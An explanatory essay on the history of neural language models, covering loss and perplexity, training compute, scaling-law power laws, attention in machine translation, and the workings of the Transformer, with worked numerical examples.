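# From attention to the Transformer to scaling laws, and the forecasts of AI capability built on them

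## Language models, loss and power laws

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next word across enormous quantities of writing. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers developed a network design that suited this task (the Transformer), trained ever larger versions of it, and found that the prediction error falls in a regular way as the model, the data and the computing power grow. They called the formulas they fitted to this pattern scaling laws. Many later forecasts of AI capability rest on those formulas, or on the looser idea that bigger models will keep getting better.

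### Predicting the next token

Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, traces language modelling to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 analysed Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* by assuming that each item in a text depends only on the few before it. Models of this kind, called n-grams, remained the practical standard until about 2010. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network for the same task. Their network represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and words with similar uses ended up with similar vectors, so training on a sentence about a dog also made the same sentence about a cat more probable. Gundersen sees no real conceptual difference between that model and today's frontier models.

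Current models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with only four candidates after "So long and thanks for": "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

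The model turns the preceding tokens into probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Most of them are in large matrices that the network multiplies its vectors by. Meta's LLaMA 3-70B has 70.4 billion parameters, about 56 billion of them in one type of matrix, according to the chapter *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Training starts from more or less random values. The training program runs a batch of text through the model and works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have made the actual next tokens more probable. This set of directions is the gradient. The program then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions and takes the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at every position.

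Jurafsky and Martin use a handful of sentences with the last word missing to explain why learning to predict the next word can produce more than a good autocomplete. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about literature. A model that fills such gaps well has learned something about the subject, along with whatever prejudices the text contains (in their last example, a professor is always "he"). The examples make it plausible that knowledge improves prediction, but they don't show how much knowledge a model of a given size will acquire, or in what order.

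### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. At a single position it equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.1 at the next:

- loss at the first position: −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats
- loss at the second position: −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 nats
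- average loss: (0.69 + 2.30) / 2 ≈ 1.50 nats
- perplexity: e^1.50 ≈ 4.5

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 4.5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits. In *FNLP lecture 6*, Lascarides gives the example of 6 bits, which is a perplexity of 2^6, or 64.

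A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, but 4.6 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, roughly where an untrained network begins.

A loss figure means little on its own. Lascarides asks students whether a cross-entropy (the technical name for this loss) of 5.2 is good, and answers that there is no way to tell, because some text is easier to predict. The loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because different tokenizers split the same passage into different numbers of tokens, which changes the average loss per token. Loss is therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same text, tokenized the same way, and preferably text that none of them saw in training. No model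 can reduce the loss to zero, because several different words could follow most sentence openings. This unpredictability sets a minimum, called the irreducible loss.

### Training compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations. For most language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

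Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats.

The six is the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies numbers in its vectors by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so this forward pass takes two operations. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the program computes two results for every matrix. The first is how the loss depends on the matrix's parameters. The second is how the loss depends on the vectors that came into the matrix, which the layers below need for their own gradients. Each result takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in *How To Scale Your Model* derives this line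 by line, and EleutherAI's *transformer math* has the same split.

The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. By the formula, training a model of that size on one pass through their 22.9 billion tokens would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 22.9 billion, or about 2 × 10^20, operations. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need about two and a half days.

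The rule ignores the computation needed to compare tokens with one another (attention), which grows with the length of the passage that the model handles at once. By the textbook's estimate, attention requires more computation than everything else only when the passage is longer than about eight times the width of the network's vectors, or around 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many matrices, N should include only the parameters used to process each token. C alone doesn't determine how long training takes, which also depends on how many of the operations can run at the same time.

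### Reading a power law

Scaling laws are mostly power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss L and compute C:

L = k × C^(−α)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − α log C. Charts in this field use logarithmic scales on both axes, where equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so that a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α.

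The exponents for language models are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted about 0.05 for compute. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. For a model that starts at 3 nats, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 10.8 |
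| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, and each tenfold increase lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before, though the line on the chart looks steady. Readers can correctly take the same chart as evidence of reliable progress or of rapidly rising cost. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. The formula does not measure whether lowering the loss by a tenth of a nat is worth ten times the money.

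Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch of logarithmic axes, so a straight line is stronger evidence of a power law when the data cover a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues' trends covered more than six orders of magnitude. A pure power law also implies that loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, which it cannot. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their lines had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it yet. If a formula includes the irreducible loss as a separate term, the power law describes only the loss above that amount, and the line for total loss bends.

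### Recurrent networks and their limits

Before the Transformer, the usual neural network for language was the recurrent network. It processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far in a vector called the hidden state:

h_t = g(U h_(t−1) + W x_t)

The new state h_t combines the previous state with the current token's vector x_t. U and W are parameter matrices that stay the same at every step, and g is a simple nonlinear function. In principle, h_t can carry information from the first word.

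In practice, a recurrent network's hidden state carries mostly recent information. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To predict "were", the network has to retain the plural "flights" after reading the nearer, singular "airline". The same vector has to serve the current prediction and preserve whatever later predictions will need. Training adds another difficulty, the vanishing gradient problem. The error signal travels backward through every step, and each step multiplies it by another factor. If those factors average 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the signal to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, and the network barely learns from distant words.

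The standard remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It adds a second vector, the context, and controls it with gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. A forget gate multiplies the old context, erasing entries where the gate's value is near 0. Entries where the value stays close to 1 can survive many steps nearly intact. An add gate selects what new information goes into the context, and an output gate selects what the current prediction can use.

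LSTMs remembered more, but only up to a point. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested trained LSTM language models by cutting off, shuffling or replacing parts of the preceding text. Text more than about 200 tokens back made almost no difference to the loss. Beyond 50 tokens, the order of the words stopped mattering but their identity still did, so the models retained something like the topic of the distant text. Changing the size of the network barely affected this range. The training sets were tiny by later standards, at 0.9 and 2.1 million tokens, but Kaplan and colleagues' comparison on billions of tokens suggests that more data would not have solved the problem. Their LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage and fell behind on later ones.

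The other limit is speed. Graphics processors are fast because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once, but a recurrent network cannot compute state 500 before state 499. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. Engineers can run many passages in parallel, but only until memory runs out. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave this sequential computation as a main reason for dropping recurrence. In the paper's comparison, a signal in a recurrent layer must pass through every step to get from the first token to the last, while attention connects any two positions directly and needs the same number of sequential steps whatever the length of the text.

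That obstacle has since turned out to be less serious than it looked in 2017. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treated the steps of a recurrent network as one large system of equations and solved them together by repeated approximation. This ran up to 665 times faster than the naive step-by-step method. They trained adapted LSTMs and similar networks with 7 billion parameters, which reached perplexities comparable to those of Transformers of about the same size. *ParaTTT* (2026) applies repeated approximation to another family of recurrent models, and describes the old trade-off between recurrence and parallel training as narrowed but not eliminated. While the scaling laws were taking shape, though, a design that could not train in parallel was a poor candidate for a very large model.

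### Loss, benchmark scores and usefulness

A scaling law predicts loss, but forecasts of AI usually concern how well a model will do on some test or what people will be able to do with it.

A benchmark score is the share of test items that a model gets right. MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law. Models with lower loss generally score higher, but one measure can change without the other. Loss is an average over every token, including commas and predictable word endings, while an exam answer may depend on just one token. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong option stays at 0.4, its loss on that token falls by 0.4 nats, but its score does not change. The score rises only when the right option passes 0.4. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that scores overstate what a model can do if benchmark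 questions, which circulate on the web, end up in its training text.

Loss is an even less direct guide to usefulness, which depends on reliability, price and which tasks people need done. Investors have nonetheless been willing to infer usefulness from predicted loss. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, the AI researcher Sam Bowman called predictable scaling "a powerful tool for driving investment", because it let research teams propose training runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the results would be economically valuable. The scaling law predicts only the loss, and it is a separate judgement that lower loss will bring abilities that customers will pay for.

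Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a story about aircraft from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. Around 1965, after years of steady gains in speed and capacity, some people expected airliners to keep getting faster and even speculated about commercial space travel. Boeing was putting its main effort into a supersonic airliner, and the 747 was something of a side project. Of the two, only the 747 went into service. Airliners have since become much cheaper to run, but they still cruise at about the same speed.

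## Attention in machine translation, 2014–2016

In 2014 the best translation programs were phrase-based. They stored large tables of short phrases with their translations, and assembled each sentence from these using several components that engineers tuned separately. That year several research groups tried to replace the whole system with one neural network trained on sentences paired with human translations. Such a network is a language model that predicts each word from the source sentence as well as the words produced so far. Researchers first added attention to language models to fix a weakness in this design.

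### One vector for a whole sentence

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translator from two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the English sentence one word at a time. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state and produces the French sentence one word at a time, taking each word it produces as its next input, until it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. The network had 384 million parameters, and training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. The decoder's only information about the English sentence was the encoder's final state, which consisted of 8,000 numbers regardless of the sentence's length.

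In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained a smaller encoder-decoder on sentences of up to 30 words and found that its translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. One test sentence was about balancing "adequate access" to licensed marijuana against a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The network's French version was about the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. A phrase-based system did not have this trouble with long sentences. Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long and complicated sentence, so some topics drop out. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, later told the newsletter Turing Post that translating this way was like reading a whole book in French and then writing the English translation from memory.

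Researchers also tried other ways to handle long sentences. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), by several of the same researchers, describes cutting a long sentence into short clauses and translating those. Sutskever and colleagues fed in each English sentence backwards, so that its first words came right before the first French words and the error signal had a short path between them. Reversing the input lowered the test perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7, and the network did only slightly worse on the longest sentences than on short ones.

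### How the mechanism works

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept a vector for every source word and let the decoder draw on all of them each time it produced a word. Dzmitry Bahdanau later told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, which involved looking back and forth between the two texts (quoted in Turing Post).

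The encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. Joining their states at word j gives a vector h_j, which describes that word together with its surroundings on both sides. Before the decoder produces target word i, a small neural network compares the decoder's latest state, s_(i−1), with each stored vector and computes a score:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_(i−1) + U h_j)

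Here v, W and U are parameters, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A high score means that source word j is relevant to target word i. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The weighted average of the stored vectors is the context vector:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The decoder combines c_i with its previous state and the previous target word to compute the probabilities for the next word.

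Suppose the source is "the black cat" and the decoder has already produced "le". The correct continuation is "chat noir", with the noun first. The vectors and scores below are invented, and real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

| Source word | Stored vector | Score for "chat" | Weight | Score for "noir" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.016 |
| black | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.114 | 4 | 0.867 |
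| cat | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.844 | 2 | 0.117 |

For "chat", the exponentials of the three scores are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 64.7, so "cat" gets a weight of 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.844. The context vector is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.844 × (3, 1), or about (2.57, 1.07), which is close to the vector for "cat". At the next step, the decoder's state is different, so the scores change and the context vector is about (0.37, 1.85), close to the vector for "black".

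The training data doesn't mark which words correspond. Every step from the scores to the final probabilities is smooth, so the gradient of the translation loss also reaches v, W and U. If a little more weight on "cat" would have made "chat" more probable, training adjusts the scoring network to increase that weight. The weights are graded because picking a single source word outright would have blocked the gradient. Graded weights also let the decoder use several source words at once. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", it needs information from "man" before it can choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'".

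The attention method must compute a score for every pair of source and target words, or 1,600 scores for a 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for ordinary sentences but warned that it might limit the method's use in other tasks.

Alex Graves had used a mechanism similar to attention in 2013 to generate handwriting, though its focus could move only forwards along the text. Jürgen Schmidhuber claims priority for networks he published in the early 1990s. Turing Post acknowledged the resemblance but found no evidence that his networks influenced the 2014 work.

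### BLEU scores and long sentences

Researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with a human translation. The scoring program takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output and calculates what share of each length also occurs in the human version. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short. Suppose the human translation is "she closed the door very quietly" and the machine produces "she closed the door very softly". The shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and their geometric mean is 0.76, so the output scores 76 even though "softly" is a good synonym. In practice the program pools the counts over thousands of sentences. Even good systems score far below 100 because valid wording that differs from the human translation lowers the score, and scores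 are comparable only on the same test set.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translators from English to French with and without attention, on 348 million words of parallel text. They trained each design once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, for about five days each. These are the BLEU scores on 3,003 news sentences:

| Longest training sentence | Without attention | With attention |
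|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. The plain models' scores fell steeply as sentences got longer, but the score of the attention model with the 50-word limit did not fall, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one source sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The plain model's translation ended with "based on his state of health", while the attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

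The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of attention, because the attention model's encoder also read in both directions and had twice as many recurrent units. But each training step took longer with attention, so in the same time the 50-word attention model made fewer than half as many parameter updates as its plain counterpart. Further training raised the attention model's score to 28.45. Moses, a standard phrase-based system, scored 33.30, helped by an extra 418 million words of text in one language. Much of the remaining gap came from rare words, since the neural networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words per language. On sentences without unknown words, the attention model scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 against 35.63.

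In late 2014, it was still unclear whether attention was necessary. On the same test set, a single LSTM by Sutskever and colleagues, with reversed input and no attention, scored 30.59 BLEU, and an ensemble of five scored 34.81. But their network was larger, ran on eight processors instead of one and had a French vocabulary of 80,000 words. Measuring attention's contribution required adding it to a network that already had the other improvements.

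Luong, Pham and Manning did this for English to German, a harder pair, in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). They started with a four-layer LSTM that scored 11.3. Reversing the source raised the score to 12.6, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorization, raised it to 14.0. A simple form of attention added 2.8 points, and refinements of it added another 2.2. With attention, quality no longer fell as sentences got longer. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports a similar result for English to French: a deep network without attention did much better than Sutskever and colleagues' design at nearly all lengths, but worse than the version with attention on long sentences. Reversing the source and adding layers had reduced the effect of the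 bottleneck but not removed it.

### Dot-product scores

Luong and colleagues also simplified the scoring by replacing the small network, which ran for every pair of words, with a dot product. They multiplied the matching entries of the decoder's state and the stored vector and added up the products, which requires no parameters. In the example above, a decoder state of (1, 1) gives the scores in the table for "chat": 1 for "the", 2 for "black" and 3 + 1 = 4 for "cat". A state of (0, 2) gives the scores for "noir". They also tried a version that puts a matrix of parameters between the two vectors.

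Luong and colleagues had little evidence on which score was best. When the decoder could draw on the whole source sentence, the plain dot product reached 18.6 BLEU and the version with a matrix 17.3. When it could draw only on a window of about 20 words around a predicted position, the matrix version scored higher, 19.0 against 18.0. Their simplified version of Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring network did poorly, and they suspected the simplification was the reason. The dot product's lasting advantage was that graphics processors can compute all the scores at once as a matrix multiplication. The Transformer uses a scaled dot product.

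In the same experiments, loss, measured as perplexity, predicted large differences in translation quality well but small ones poorly. Luong and colleagues observed a strong correlation between perplexity and translation quality. From their first system to their best single attention model, before a separate fix for unknown words, perplexity fell from 10.6 to 5.9 and BLEU rose from 11.3 to 19.0. But two models with the same perplexity, 6.1, had BLEU scores of 18.6 and 17.3.

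### Attention within a single text

In all these systems, attention connected two texts. In 2016 researchers began to use it within a single text, so that a model could use other words in the same sentence when processing each word. This is now usually called self-attention.

Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, addressed the weakness of recurrent networks described in the previous section, that a single state has to summarize everything so far. Their network stored a separate pair of vectors for each earlier word. At every new word, it scored the earlier words and replaced the LSTM's previous state with weighted averages of their vectors. On a small standard collection of newspaper text, this lowered the perplexity of a single-layer network from 115 to 108, a reduction of about 0.06 nats in loss. The change did not make the network faster,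 because it still had to process the text in order.

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, removed the recurrent network. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, "Bob is awake" follows and "It is sunny outside" is a contradiction. A person can often decide this by matching a few words, such as "cannot sleep" with "awake". The model also matched words, using dot-product attention to find, for each word, a weighted average of the matching words in the other sentence. A small network then compared each word with its match, and another classified the pair from the sum of these comparisons.

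This model got 86.3 per cent of the test pairs right with 382,000 parameters, not counting word vectors, while Cheng and colleagues' network used 3.4 million to reach the same accuracy. Adding self-attention within each sentence raised the score to 86.8 per cent. Because no step depended on the previous word, a processor could handle all the words in parallel. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the co-authors, co-wrote the Transformer paper a year later.

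The basic version ignored word order, and the version with self-attention had only a rough measure of the distance between words. Both versions wrongly judged that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" follows from a sentence in which horses pull a carriage holding people and a dog. Parikh and colleagues limited their conclusion to this task, where matching pairs of words seemed to matter more than representing the whole sentence. Their model could classify sentences but not generate them.

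### Google's translator and the expectations of the time

Attention reached a mass-market product within two years. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described a translator with eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder and Bahdanau-style attention between them. They reported that it cut translation errors by about 60 per cent compared with Google's phrase-based system. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 isolated sentences per language pair from 0 to 6, and "error" here means the shortfall from the score for human translations. From Chinese to English, for example, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 per cent of the gap.

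The work also showed that BLEU can rise without an improvement in human ratings. Further training that directly optimized BLEU raised the network's English-to-French score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues left this extra training out of their tests on Google's own data.

Wu and colleagues designed their model around the constraints of recurrence. They spread its layers over eight GPUs and let each layer start before the one below had finished the sentence. An encoder layer that reads in both directions has to finish the sentence before the next layer can start, so they used only one, at the bottom. Training a basic English-to-French model still took about six days on 96 GPUs.

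Most researchers saw attention as an addition that helped recurrent networks handle long inputs. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015) describes it as a way for the decoder to retrieve information from a memory, and cites recent work that had found it crucial. Parikh and colleagues noted that nearly everyone used it with LSTMs.

The forecasts in these papers were modest. Bahdanau and colleagues called their design a promising step towards better translation and "a better understanding of natural languages in general", but did not predict that one system would translate, answer questions and write programs. Sutskever and colleagues expected their method to do well, given enough training data, on other tasks that turn one sequence into another, such as question answering. They also argued that if people can solve a task very rapidly, a large network can probably learn it from enough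 labelled examples. According to *The Future of AI* (2024), Sutskever made a bolder claim in a 2014 talk, saying that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He returned to the claim in a talk ten years later, when the paper won a NeurIPS Test of Time award (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, 2024). This broad forecast was based on the size of the network and the amount of training data, not on attention.

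Bahdanau has said he "did not have the foresight" to see attention as the core operation of a network. When he read the Transformer paper in 2017, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

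## The Transformer, 2017

Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google wrote the paper that impressed Bahdanau. Their Transformer still translated text using an encoder and a decoder, but neither contained a recurrent network. They kept attention and added a few simple parts to do what recurrence had done, such as keeping track of word order.

The standard Transformer, called the base model, has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. It represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. In each layer, attention first brings information from other positions into each vector, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. After the last decoder layer, one more matrix and a softmax turn each vector into probabilities for the next token.

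### Queries, keys and values

In Bahdanau's translator, each stored vector had two uses. The scoring network compared it with the decoder's state, and the decoder then averaged it into the context vector. The Transformer gives these uses separate vectors. It multiplies each token's vector x by three parameter matrices:

- query: q = xW_Q, which the program compares with the keys of all tokens
- key: k = xW_K, which determines how well the token matches a query
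- value: v = xW_V, which goes into the weighted average

The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. If the queries, keys and values for a whole text are the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, a single formula covers every token:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For a text of n tokens, QKᵀ is an n × n table of scores. The softmax turns each row into weights, and multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each token. The number d is the length of a query or key.

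In a Google blog post, *Transformer* (2017), Jakob Uszkoreit used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", where the last word determines the meaning of "bank". A shorter example is "the river bank", with invented vectors of dimension d = 4. Suppose the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
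| the | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The softmax of the scaled scores gives "river" a weight of 0.665. The output for "bank" is therefore mostly from "river": 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2), or about (2.75, 0.58). The same matrix multiplications also produce the outputs for "the" and "river", each from its own query.

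Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In the base model d is 64, so typical scores would be around 8 in size. When two scores differ by 8, the softmax gives the higher one 99.97 per cent of the weight, and the gradient is so close to zero that training barely adjusts the scores. After division by 8, the same two scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the gradient is nearly 600 times larger. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled scores would cause this problem. They cited earlier work in which unscaled dot products did worse than Bahdanau-style scoring for long vectors, but did not report a test of their own model without the scaling.

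### Several heads

A single set of weights gives each token one average. Processing a verb may require information from both its subject and its object, which one average would blend. The base model runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own matrices, which turn the 512-number vectors into queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The model joins the eight outputs into a 512-number vector and multiplies it by another matrix. Because the heads are narrow, all eight take about as much computation as one full-width head.

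Some heads learned recognizable functions. In one example from the fifth encoder layer, many heads connected "making" with the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Uszkoreit gave two sentences, one in which "it" refers to an animal and one in which "it" refers to a street. French needs a different pronoun for each because the nouns differ in gender. The Transformer translated both correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not, and one head's weights for "it" shifted between the two nouns to match the meaning. These examples were hand-picked and don't establish what most heads do.

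### Position, feed-forward layers and normalization

Attention alone ignores word order. If someone shuffles the input, every token gets the same output as before, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look alike. The Transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Its entries come in pairs:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

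Each pair behaves like a clock hand. The fastest completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 63,000. For the fastest pair, position 0 gives (0, 1), position 1 gives (0.84, 0.54) and position 2 gives (0.91, −0.42). Moving a fixed number of tokens along the text turns each hand by a fixed angle, wherever the move starts. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to make relative positions easy to learn, and they hoped the formula would also work on texts longer than those in training. The formula produced no better translations than position vectors learned as ordinary parameters.

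After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position on its own:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the feed-forward network, the first matrix widens each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max operation replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix reduces the result to 512 numbers again. All positions share the same matrices, but each layer has its own. In an encoder layer, the feed-forward matrices have about 2.1 million parameters, compared with about 1.05 million in the attention matrices.

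Each of these operations, or sub-layers, only adds to the vector it receives:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

The "x +" is a residual connection. It lets the error signal travel backward through the addition without having to pass through every matrix. LayerNorm rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread, which keeps them from growing or shrinking across layers.

Decoder layers have an additional attention sub-layer between the other two. Its queries come from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, so it serves the same purpose as attention in the earlier translators. The base model has 65 million parameters, of which about 19 million are the vectors for its 37,000 vocabulary items. The final matrix that produces the probabilities reuses those vectors.

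### The mask

During training the program already has the correct translation and gives the decoder all of it at once, shifted by one position. Without a precaution, the decoder could predict each word by copying it from the next position. The program therefore sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. With invented queries for "the" and "river" as well, the weights for "the river bank" would be:

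| Query from | the | river | bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| bank | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |

The model must predict "river" using only "the", and "bank" using only "the river". A single pass through a text of 1,000 tokens trains the model on about 1,000 predictions in parallel, each based only on earlier tokens.

The Transformer can process tokens in parallel only when the text already exists. To generate new text, it must produce each token before starting on the next. "Attention Is All You Need" lists making generation less sequential as a goal for later research.

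### Comparison with recurrent layers

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by the number of operations, how many of those must run in sequence, and how many steps a signal takes between the two most distant positions. In the table, n is the number of tokens and d is now the width of the token vectors. A convolutional layer combines each token with its neighbours in a window of k tokens.

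| Layer | Operations | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | log_k(n) |
| Self-attention limited to r neighbours | r × n × d | constant | n / r |

For a 50-token sentence and a width of 512, the formulas give 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. The counts are equal at 512 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, self-attention needs 12.8 billion operations and the recurrent layer 1.3 billion.

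These figures understate the Transformer's arithmetic because they omit the feed-forward network and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Those add about 12 × n × d² multiplications per encoder layer, whereas an LSTM layer needs about 8 × n × d² in total. On an ordinary sentence, a Transformer layer therefore does at least as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer. Its advantage is that it can do the arithmetic for different words in parallel.

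Each training batch contained about 25,000 source tokens, the equivalent of 500 sentences of 50 tokens each. A recurrent layer would process such a batch in 50 rounds, multiplying 500 vectors by its matrices in each round and finishing one round before starting the next. A Transformer layer multiplies all 25,000 vectors at once. If the batch consisted of 1,000-token passages instead, the recurrent layer would need 1,000 rounds of only 25 vectors each, which would leave most of a graphics processor idle. The Transformer's feed-forward network would still multiply 25,000 vectors at once. Uszkoreit put the gain in training speed at up to tenfold.

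Convolutional translators, such as ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already removed most of the sequential steps, but they needed more layers to connect words that were farther apart. In a Transformer, every encoder layer directly connects each word in the source sentence to every other word.

### The quadratic cost

For a text of n tokens, each attention head computes an n × n table of scores, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores. A head computes 2,500 scores for a 50-token sentence and a trillion for a million tokens, a length that many models released in 2026 accept. This computation was minor for most of the period when researchers were fitting scaling laws, because texts were short compared with the width of the models. It matters a great deal for an agent that has to keep a large codebase or days of its own work in context.

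Generation also takes memory. The program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 stores 256 KiB per token. A single conversation at the model's full context length of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 32 GiB.

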